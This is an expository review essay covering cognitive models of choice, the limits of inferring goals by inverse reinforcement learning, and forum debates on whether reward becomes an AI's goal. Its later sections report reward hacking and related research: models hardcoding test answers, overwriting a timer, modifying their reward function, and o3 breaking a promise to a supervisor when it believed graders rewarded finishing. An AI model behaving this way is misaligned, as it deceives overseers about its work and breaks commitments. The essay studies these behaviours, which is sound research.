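CORE beat the Transformer in all 62 studies and Centaur in 47. Binz and Schulz conclude that CORE relies on all its components, but some matter much more than others. Removing the extra layers lowers the score by ten percentage points, while removing prediction errors, the best-known principle on the list, lowers it by half a percentage point. They trained CORE from a single random starting point, so it's hard to know how stable the smallest differences are.

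Binz and Schulz also simulated CORE far more widely than anyone had simulated Centaur. Language-model agents wrote a simulator for each experiment and a script to test the main effects that the original study had reported. Binz and Schulz kept 67 effects that the original human data reproduced under the same analysis. CORE reproduced 50 of them. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction in the simulation, or absent where the study had predicted no effect. The version without forgetting reproduced 42, and the version with one layer reproduced only 22.

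CORE did best on exploration, where it reproduced all 11 effects, and on reinforcement learning, where it reproduced 10 of 11. It reproduced only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement. Some of those tasks require knowledge from outside the laboratory, such as which sentences are grammatical, and CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

Other failures concern learning itself. People learned two sorting rules better by practising them one at a time than by practising them mixed together, but CORE did not show this benefit. In another task, CORE improved with practice but people did not. It also did not reproduce the usual sign of planning in one of three two-step experiments. Nor did it reproduce the finding that intuitive instructions make people plan more, which is central to Feher da Silva and Hare's criticism of that task. CORE has no planning mechanism, and these last two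 failures suggest that a later version could add one.

Six of the 17 missed effects were in the right direction but not significant. Some of these were also unreliable in people, reappearing in only 65 to 85 per cent of cases when Binz and Schulz drew new samples from the original participants.

### Psychological principles or a sequence model

Engineers already use a very similar memory in language models. Binz and Schulz acknowledge borrowing from several such designs, including Gated Delta Networks, which also combine forgetting with a delta rule. They say CORE differs because it only writes to memory and reads from it. The psychological description can still be right even though the equation is shared, just as the Kalman filter can describe an animal despite its origins in engineering. But the description has to match how CORE uses the equation, and in places it does so only loosely.

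Prediction errors are the clearest case. In Rescorla and Wagner's experiments, a light leads an animal to expect food before the food arrives. Each layer of CORE instead computes the key from the same input that it then compares with the memory, so the error measures how much of that input the memory doesn't yet contain. The error is therefore closer to novelty than to a failed expectation about what comes next. This also helps to explain why a single layer does so badly. As Binz and Schulz note, one layer can recognise familiar input but can't learn which outcomes follow which choices. The model links successive events only when several layers work together, in ways nobody has yet described.

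Phonemes may have improved the model simply because they require fewer parameters. Binz and Schulz instead cite theories of speech perception. The version that took word fragments as input needed about 1.75 million parameters to represent its vocabulary, compared with 11,136 for phonemes. It fitted the training data better but new data worse, as expected of a model with too many parameters. A version that took letters as input would also have a small vocabulary, so testing it could show whether speech sounds matter.

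Binz and Schulz offer further evidence from CORE's internal quantities. In the fifth layer, learning rates tended to fall during a game, as they do in a Kalman filter that is becoming more certain, and memories faded faster at the boundary between games. The most striking curves show the single feature, out of 128, with the largest consistent change. The patterns were weaker across the whole layer, where learning rates fell on average in 89 features and memories became shorter at boundaries in 94. These results are interesting because training rewarded only the prediction of choices. But the boundary also has distinctive wording, so CORE may have learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to the end of an event.

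Binz and Schulz themselves give the strongest reason for caution, which is that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not. No psychological theory determines how it computes its keys, learning rates and forgetting factors. The dimensions they report imply that about 87 per cent of the model's parameters are weights that compute these quantities and its queries. The principles specify that the model forgets, for instance, but training determines what it forgets and when. Binz and Schulz fairly describe CORE as an intermediate step between a classical cognitive model and a black box.

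### No experiment left out

CORE's results also don't show that it can predict behaviour in a new experiment. Binz and Schulz held out up to a tenth of the sessions in each study, with a maximum of 100, and trained on the rest, so every study in the test also appeared in the training data. In the simulations, CORE generated its own choices, but human results from the same experiments had helped to set its parameters. Reproducing 50 effects with one small model is an achievement, but nobody has shown that the model could have predicted any of them.

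This also affects the comparison with Centaur. The 62 studies include the three-option bandit and the logical-reasoning experiment that Binz and colleagues deliberately kept out of Centaur's training, whereas CORE learned from other participants in both. The transcripts were also new, because Binz and Schulz had used a language model to rewrite them. CORE's lead therefore partly reflects its familiarity with the material, and Centaur's knowledge of ordinary language might matter more on an experiment new to both models.

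The missing test is to fit CORE with whole studies left out, then simulate those studies. This would take little computing power by current standards. Fitting CORE takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so ten fits, each leaving out a different tenth of the studies, would take about ten days.

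## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Centaur and CORE predict people's choices without identifying the goals behind them. Knowing the goals would help predict choices in situations that no experiment has covered. If you know that a commuter avoids hills, you can guess her route after a bridge closes, even if no bridge has closed before. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), researchers try to infer such goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and searches for a good policy. IRL starts with the policy and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers using IRL have to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions.

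Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of car taxes in Denmark by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effects of a lower tax, so the researchers estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate lower taxes. They concluded that cutting the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would make most citizens better off, increase tax revenue and reduce pollution. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

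AI safety researchers have a more ambitious use in mind. People find it hard to write down everything they want from a machine, so perhaps the machine could work it out by watching them.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose an agent picks A over B 75 per cent of the time. Researchers often assume that such an agent follows the softmax rule, so that the odds of A over B are exp(β(u_A − u_B)), where u is utility. The observed odds are 3 to 1, so β(u_A − u_B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This is one equation with two unknowns:

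| Assumed β | u_A − u_B | The agent, on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | Prefers A |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | Prefers A more strongly, but chooses more randomly |
| −1 | −1.10 | Prefers B, but tends to choose what it likes less |

All three fit the data equally well, and watching the agent for longer would only measure the 75 per cent more precisely.

Confusing β = 1 with β = 0.5 usually does little harm, because it only doubles every inferred utility, and utility has no natural unit. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about tasks with many steps. The scale matters, though, if a machine has to weigh one person's gain against another's. Confusing β = 1 with β = −1 is much worse, because the inferred wishes are the reverse of the agent's real ones. A smoker who wants to quit but lights up three times out of four belongs in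 the last row of the table.

More options make it possible to test the softmax rule, but not to determine the sign of β. If an agent picks A over B 75 per cent of the time and B over C 75 per cent of the time, the odds of A over C should be 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If the agent picks A over C only 80 per cent of the time, no fixed utilities and single β can explain its choices. But an agent with β = −1 and the sign of every utility reversed would also pick A over C 90 per cent of the time.

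The formula also leaves open why the agent sometimes picks B. In IRL, researchers usually treat these choices as mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent always picks the best option, but for reasons the researcher can only partly see. A driver might take the longer road because she needs petrol. A machine designed to help the agent should correct the choice of B if it is a mistake, but respect it if the agent has such reasons.

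Developers of language models also depend on this formula when they train a reward function on people's choices between pairs of answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that these comparisons identify only differences in reward, and only among the kinds of answer that people compared.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns an agent's reward function into its policy, including the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. More observation can't help, because the result holds even if the observer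 knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest combination of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the combination, much as AIXI's prior does. They show that some absurd combinations are then among the simplest:

- a planner that ignores the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything
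- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

Running the true planner on the true reward function produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy can't be much longer than the shortest program for that planner and reward function together. Each absurd combination of planner and reward function needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so its shortest program can't be much longer either. The true combination can also be reversed without making its program much longer. An agent that tries to minimise the negative of its reward behaves exactly like one that tries to maximise the reward, and its program might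 differ only in having "min" for "max" and a minus sign.

The difference in length between the absurd combinations and the true one depends on the programming language, which is a weak point in the argument. Somebody could design a language in which the absurd combinations needed 20 bits more than the true one, and a prior like AIXI's would then make the true one about a million times as probable. More evidence can make up for the choice of language in AIXI's predictions, but not here, because all the combinations predict the same behaviour. Someone who chose a language to get sensible goals would be building in the answer they were trying to infer.

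Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true combination is more complex than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main reason is that separating preferences from errors takes many judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. For example, Savage decided that his first answer to Allais's problem was a mistake, but someone else might give the same answer and insist that it is what they want. The conjecture is plausible, but the practical conclusion requires only that simplicity doesn't favour the true combination.

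However, the absurd combinations may still contain the agent's goal. The shortest program for a chess computer's moves probably contains a search procedure and a test for checkmate. A planner that ignores its reward function and outputs those moves would have to contain the same test, so the goal is still there, but in the planner instead of the reward function. To find it, an observer would need a criterion for which part of a program counts as a goal, and simplicity doesn't provide one.

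### Which wrong assumptions do harm

In practice, researchers assume a planner that they know is somewhat wrong and hope that the inferred goals will be nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is justified, given unlimited data. If the researcher assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any departure from that assumption can make the inferred goals wrong. Assuming the softmax rule instead gives a reward function with the right optimal policy, as long as the agent takes the best actions more often than any others in every situation. But that reward function ranks all policies correctly only if the agent really follows the softmax rule, with a positive β that may differ from the assumed one.

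Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then cocoa. The cocoa is at the front of the shelf, so this person picks tea 60 per cent of the time, cocoa 30 per cent and coffee 10 per cent. An observer who assumes the softmax rule will infer that tea is the favourite, but will also rank cocoa above coffee. A machine that shops for this person using that ranking will choose correctly when tea is in stock, but will buy cocoa instead of coffee when it isn't.

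The action that people with systematic biases take most often may not be the best one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a person who plans only a few steps ahead and so walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further away. An observer who assumes the softmax rule infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming the softmax rule made inference far worse than the biases did when the observer knew about them. Some known biases even made inference easier.

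Skalse and Abate also considered the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now. Economists often treat γ as known, although published estimates for people vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee nearly correct inferred goals, although in 2022 they had thought it would presumably lead to them.

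Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9 and infers a reward function that includes a bonus of 900 for entering a shop and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. On entry, the future penalty counts as 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the two amounts cancel and don't affect the predicted behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can never rule out such additions, even if the observer has the right planner. Now suppose the person's real γ is 0.89. The penalty counts as only 890, so a machine that used the inferred rewards with the real γ would value every pointless trip to the shop at 10. If the bonus and penalty were a hundred times larger, it would value each trip at 1,000.

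Errors in the assumed probabilities of an action's outcomes have a similar effect. A gain of 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 cancel if each has a 50 per cent chance, but if the gain really has a 51 per cent chance and the loss 49 per cent, the gamble is worth 20 on average. An arbitrarily small error in γ or in these probabilities can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

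Small errors in the observed choices can also reverse the inferred preference. With β = 1, an agent picks A 50.25 per cent of the time if A's utility is 0.01 higher than B's, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so an error of half a percentage point is enough. The reversal hardly matters if the agent is nearly indifferent, but it is serious if the agent has a strong preference and chooses erratically, which would produce the same near-even choices.

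These results describe the worst case. A reward function that gives huge rewards at the door of a shop is implausible, and Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such functions might avoid some of the problems. But anyone who excludes them is assuming something about the agent's goals before looking at its behaviour.

### When better models of people help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They also proved that a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause a huge error in the inferred goals, but their proof requires a person who departs from the planner at exactly the actions in the data, which they considered unlikely in practice.

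For their positive result, they assumed that one reward function fits the data best and that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose vanilla less often, making it more rewarding still must never lead them to choose vanilla more often. Under these assumptions, the average squared error in the reward parameters is at most

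(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how strongly concave the function is. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had false beliefs or planned only a short way ahead, and then with real people. Ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the assumed planner step by step from nearly optimal play towards this imitation. As the planner came closer to the imitation, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank, and small errors in the planner never caused large errors in the inference.

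This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the planner by mixing in the right answer. A psychologist who adds one real bias to a model but leaves out another may not make the model more accurate. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, either the position of the pad or the value of a goal. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with tiny values can be very close together and still rank everything in opposite orders.

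The two teams' results are compatible. A rough model of how a pilot plans may be enough if the observer knows the pilot is trying to land on a pad and only needs to find out where the pad is. But if the pilot could want anything, even an excellent model doesn't guarantee that the observer will infer the right goal.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that attributed this to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. They therefore tried to learn the planner with a neural network instead of assuming one.

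Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine both what they want and how they plan, so a researcher who wants to infer both must assume something else. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal. They simulated twelve kinds of person moving around small mazes, with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the simulated people's actions after the walls moved.

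| Method | Reward earned, average of all twelve | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume the softmax rule | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner from a random start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network that started with no assumption about the person's rationality predicted actions best but was almost useless for finding goals. Presumably its planner and its reward function had adapted to each other, so the rewards it inferred made sense only with that planner. Accurate predictions, even in a changed environment, are therefore poor evidence that a model has found the right goals.

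Shah and colleagues considered their findings mixed. Learning the planner worked better on average than making a wrong assumption, but neural networks plan imprecisely. When the person planned optimally, an exact planner achieved 98 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 87 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by not learning a planner. It trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to infer a reward function directly from new behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' mazes, the network recovered nearly all the reward for every kind of person. In another test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the demonstrations showed only reaching towards that place, without picking anything up. With the rewards inferred from these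 gestures, the robot closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent with the true rewards.

The method needs many examples with known rewards, and it works only if the people it is used on behave like those in the examples. Researchers know the rewards in a simulation because they wrote them. They can pay real participants for points, but the participants may care more about finishing early or satisfying their curiosity. In the four-key experiment that Eckstein and colleagues analysed, pay did not depend on points.

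Most of these methods also assume that the person's policy stays the same. Someone who tries a poor option early in a bandit task may only be finding out how much reward it gives, but an observer who assumes she already knows will infer that she likes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead treats the person as still learning, and assumes less about how she learns than earlier work on the problem did.

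### Where the missing premise could come from

None of these methods infers goals from behaviour alone, for the reason given by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Each also needs a premise about the agent, but that premise can be modest. In the softmax example, knowing that β is positive is enough to tell which option the agent prefers. Some premises can also be at least partly checked against evidence other than the behaviour they are meant to explain.

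Researchers can also get evidence about what people want by asking them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people first demonstrate a task freely, then again after the researchers tell them to attend to features they may have neglected. The method gives those features a higher β in the second set of demonstrations because the person was attending to them. The researchers still had to choose the high and low values of β, which they did using simulated feedback. Answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. They help only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so truthfully. We can test that assumption where we have other evidence of what someone wants, but we then have to assume it also holds where we don't.

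An agent's inner workings also make its goals hard to infer, because different combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even stronger. She calls, so the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines the role of beliefs in this problem, specifically which actions remain possible in a new situation when an agent's behaviour hasn't established how it thinks the world works.

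If Alice were a program, we could read her code and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. We can't learn this from her behaviour in that hand. But reading the code only works if the parts of the program are what their names suggest, which was not always true of Kasenberg and colleagues' evolved programs. Brains and neural networks don't come with names for their parts. We could instead watch Alice play when she can see Bob's cards, which would let us tell the two explanations apart if we assume that she still wants the same thing and knows how to get it.

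## Ideal agents or existing minds as evidence about future AI

Every method of inferring goals needs an agent that researchers can watch, question or take apart, so researchers have to use other evidence for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Some study ideal agents, expecting very capable machines to resemble them. Others study existing minds, mainly people and current AI systems, and try to work out how these came to have their goals. The two camps have argued since at least 2018 about which evidence is better, mostly in essays and comments on internet forums.

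### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether a theory of intelligence would be more like the theory of momentum in physics or of evolutionary fitness in biology. Physicists can define momentum with a precise equation and prove things about it. Biologists rely just as heavily on fitness, but no biologist can write a simple formula for it in terms of an organism's traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People who hold this view tend to believe that there is an ideal way to make decisions, or that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they do no obvious harm.

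Ngo was sceptical of such ideas because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks looks messy, though he didn't claim they were all false. He worried most about extrapolation. We predict our friends fairly well by treating them as having consistent beliefs and goals, but doing the same with a far more intelligent agent might be like using Newton's physics at high speeds, where it is slightly wrong, or like a caveman reasoning about outer space from his experience of throwing stones. Ngo later restated the disagreement as one about how much we can learn about the machines people will build by considering the limit of unlimited intelligence. He pointed out that "perfect fitness" makes no sense, even though fitness is a useful concept.

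Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied that his research did not depend on realism about rationality. He thought rationality was probably more like fitness, but noted that biologists still need the theory of evolution. He also objected that much of his field, including work on logical induction, studies limited reasoners. Ngo answered that if the ideal is incoherent, adding realistic limits to it may not help much.

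An exact theory can include a quantity that nobody can derive, as evolutionary theory does with fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish carry a gene variant and leave 1.1 descendants for every 1 that the others leave. Carriers will make up 0.55/1.05, or 52 per cent, of the next generation, and 72 per cent after ten generations. A biologist who can measure the 1.1 can calculate this without any formula linking traits to fitness. Utilities might play the same role in a theory of agents, but they are harder to measure. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to language models predicted the models' choices but not their effort.

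Another participant argued that rough concepts are a poor foundation for engineering. Programmers can write x + y and build on each other's code without thinking about the circuits that add the numbers, because this abstraction almost never fails. He added that a biologist who wants to find out how antidepressants work should study animals that take them rather than the concept of fitness. Demski answered that a safety argument doesn't need an accurate model of everything. In computer security, a good argument depends on a few assumptions that are each very likely, and a system that relies on an exact model of its attackers is less secure. This is a reasonable standard, but security engineers can attack their own systems to find out which assumptions fail, and a theory of future agents needs some substitute for those attacks.

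In the discussion of Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay defending purely mathematical research, Ngo wrote that he now holds a position very close to the one he had criticised. He also thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Some people value diamonds

The website Arbital, which hosted a well-known version of the coherence argument, also posed the problem of describing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond seems an easy goal to define because it consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The suggested approaches started from variants of AIXI.

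In 2022 Turner, who had proved the power-seeking theorems, argued that ideal agents such as AIXI were the wrong place to start, an idea he credited to Quintin Pope. Some people value diamonds, so a causal explanation of how they came to do so must exist, even if nobody knows it yet, whereas there may be no way to make AIXI value diamonds. Turner compared the AIXI proposals to a friend suggesting that you look for your lost phone at an exact latitude and longitude. The phone could be there, but the friend has no reason to pick that spot. Turner also expected the first human-level AI systems to acquire their values by learning, much as a person does over a lifetime, and very differently from AIXI.

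An explanation is guaranteed to exist, but it could be too long or too specific to the human brain for engineers to use. It would also explain only why people like diamonds, which is much less than Arbital asked for, since someone who wants a diamond ring doesn't want to turn the planet into diamonds. One commenter doubted that anyone values diamonds for their chemistry rather than the status they bring, and Turner replied that he felt weakly attracted to owning some. The argument works better for people who care about their dogs or their families, because this kind of attachment to things in the world is closer to what safety researchers want from a machine.

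### Would human mechanisms scale?

Many critics agreed that people's values have causes but doubted that the same causes would produce the same values in a much more powerful mind. People are roughly equal in strength to each other but not to animals, which they often treat badly. One commenter described how this equality may lead people to protect the weak. Healthy people have a reason to support rules that protect the sick, because they may fall ill themselves, and once such rules exist, people may extend them to those who never had any power. A machine that could never become weak would lack the original motive for supporting such rules.

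Defenders of Turner and Pope pointed to parents who love their children and to vegans who care about animals. They also offered the analogy that no bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamic principles that keep birds in the air also apply to aircraft that carry far more. They argued that one has to understand a mechanism before judging whether it will scale.

One defender thought that the differences between people were also encouraging. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people amounts to halving the group about ten times, since 2^10 is 1,024. If so little selection makes a large difference, more might be achievable. But we would be judging those people by how they behave with ordinary amounts of power, so the selection would also favour some who would behave badly if nobody could stop them.

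Another objection was that evolution gave people empathy because it helped their ancestors survive, and AI systems will not face the same pressures. Turner replied that this explains why the human learning process exists but not how it works. A child's brain learns to care about other people within a few years, and engineers might be able to copy whatever makes that happen without repeating evolution.

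The history of flight partly supports this reply. Wilbur Wright concluded from watching birds that they roll by changing the angle of their wing tips. Other inventors had imagined steering an aircraft with a rudder while it stayed level, like a ship. The birds helped him see that an aircraft should lean into its turns, but not how to build one that could. He found his method later, while idly twisting a cardboard box. The brothers could then test each idea on kites and gliders. Studying people might similarly help researchers ask better questions about values, but the analogy doesn't show that a solution found in people would still work in a mind too powerful to test safely.

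It is also unclear how well people keep their values as their circumstances change. Before reliable contraception, people's wishes to have sex and to have children were hard to separate. Afterwards, many people sought sex without children. One commenter argued that we call this keeping our true values only because we decided afterwards which values were the true ones. Turner replied that he wanted to learn how people cope with such changes, not to copy the result. That is a sensible aim, but to recognise success a researcher must already have some idea of what the person valued before the change. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that researchers can't infer this from behaviour alone.

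### Reasons for formal problems

Other critics defended the formal research. One said nobody expects a real AI system to look like AIXI. Theorists use it as a provisional stand-in, much as computer scientists use imaginary machines with unlimited memory to study how hard problems are. People may be an easy case of the general problem, so a method that works for them may not extend to machines.

Turner asked how anyone knew that substituting AIXI for a trained network was harmless. Programmers have used computational complexity theory for decades and know roughly when it misleads them, for example when an algorithm is fast in theory but too slow on any input of practical size. Theorists have no such experience with Turner's case.

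Turner conceded in a note added to his essay that there might be valid reasons to study the diamond problem using AIXI, and said he was objecting to the jump from one to the other without evidence. The remaining dispute was mostly about how researchers should divide their time. A sceptic compared the slogan that people are an untapped source of evidence to saying that atomic nuclei contain a lot of energy, which is true but useless without a way to extract it. A defender answered that physicists had tried hard to extract nuclear energy, whereas hardly any alignment researchers had tried to study how people form values.

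### Does reward become a goal?

Turner had applied this approach to reinforcement learning (RL) in another 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward changes an agent during training but does not necessarily become what the agent wants. Many people at the time assumed that a machine trained with reward would want reward and would take control of whatever supplied it.

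A simple version of one RL algorithm shows what he meant. Suppose a robot sees some rubbish and picks it up with probability p. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that it does so. If the robot picks up the rubbish and receives reward r, the algorithm changes L as follows, where η sets the size of the step:

L ← L + ηr(1 − p)

With p = 0.5, η = 0.4 and r = 1, L rises from 0 to 0.2, and p rises to about 0.55. The reward appears in the rule that changes the robot, but the robot doesn't have to observe or represent it. Training strengthens whatever processing led the robot to pick up the rubbish. If that processing recognised rubbish and moved an arm towards it, training strengthens those skills. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if they had helped produce the action.

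Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this need not favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot is rewarded exactly when the rubbish reaches the bin, a robot that wants reward and one that wants tidy rooms will score the same. He also pointed out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people have this goal. A robot that already wanted tidy rooms would also have a reason to leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

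Some theorems guarantee that an RL algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Turner objected that their conditions fail in practice. One such algorithm spreads the value of a very rewarding state back to every state from which the agent could reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person who learned this way would eventually set off to get it. But the guarantee requires the agent to try every option, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

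These arguments show that reward needn't become a goal, but they are weaker grounds for predicting that it won't. If two goals produce the same score, the score doesn't favour the harmless one either. Turner also noted that training an agent on many different tasks may reinforce thoughts about reward in all of them, while skills such as solving mazes help with only a few. He restricted his analysis to a class of algorithms that adjust the policy directly, and had not worked out what would happen to a language model already trained on most of the internet. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, notes that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

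### Cheating on tests

Language models trained with RL later began to cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. Many people asked whether this refuted Turner. In a follow-up on his website, he said it didn't, because finding an unintended way to satisfy a test differs from wanting the reward signal for its own sake. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

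That figure is evidence against reward-seeking by tampering, but a model can also choose ordinary actions because it expects them to earn reward. Turner accepted that nobody knew how to test for this reliably. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may want reward, may want something that reward helps it achieve, or may just be using "reward" to mean doing well.

Commenters on the forum version, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, questioned the distinction itself. In one case, a model told to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Whether this counts as tampering depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or supplies information to it. Another commenter thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what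 people intended, and that this could become dangerous for similar reasons.

Turner also withdrew an argument based on how people learn. People come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and he had expected trained machines to acquire their main goals before they understood reward. But a language model has read about reward before RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The mistake is instructive for anyone who uses people as evidence about AI, because the human example depended on an order of learning that is reversed in language models.

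### An experiment on beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested part of the question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. If a model acts to get a high score from its grader, the program that scores its answers, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour. The researchers changed these beliefs by training two copies of each model on invented articles and textbooks, because models often recognise a test when the prompt describes the grader's preferences. For example, one copy learned that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and that users dislike it, while the other learned the opposite.

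*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, explains why the researchers needed two copies. A model might write more compact loops simply because the articles it read mention them so often. Both copies read about compact loops, so this effect should largely cancel out when the researchers subtract one copy's rate from the other's. If the first copy used compact loops 90 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

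The team applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in an RL run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The articles stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
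|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version was therefore honest mostly when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Beliefs about the grader also tended to become more influential during training, on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. The influence of users relative to OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law changed comparatively little. RL apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

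To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to flatter users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training the same two base models on coding tasks that allow cheating, to see what else they would learn. As the title indicates, cheating did not lead to the severe misbehaviour some researchers had feared.

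The results count against the simplest reading of Turner's essay, which is that RL strengthens useful habits, while beliefs about reward have little influence. A model with only a habit of finishing tasks would have broken its promise about equally often in both conditions. But the results don't refute his central prediction. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A counterexample would have to fit that definition, try to influence the reward signal itself, and have become like this through ordinary training. The model in the promise test didn't tamper with its reward, and it never had to choose between reward and completing the task. The method also can't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and the two could behave very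 differently once nobody was grading them.

### Altair's case for theory without experiments

Altair works on agent foundations, the attempt to find a general mathematical theory of agents. When people ask what experiments he plans to run, as they often do, he says he can't think of one that would help with his current work, which is reading mathematics and trying to formulate theorems. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist, and building one to experiment on could be fatal. He thinks existing AI models don't show the phenomenon he is studying.

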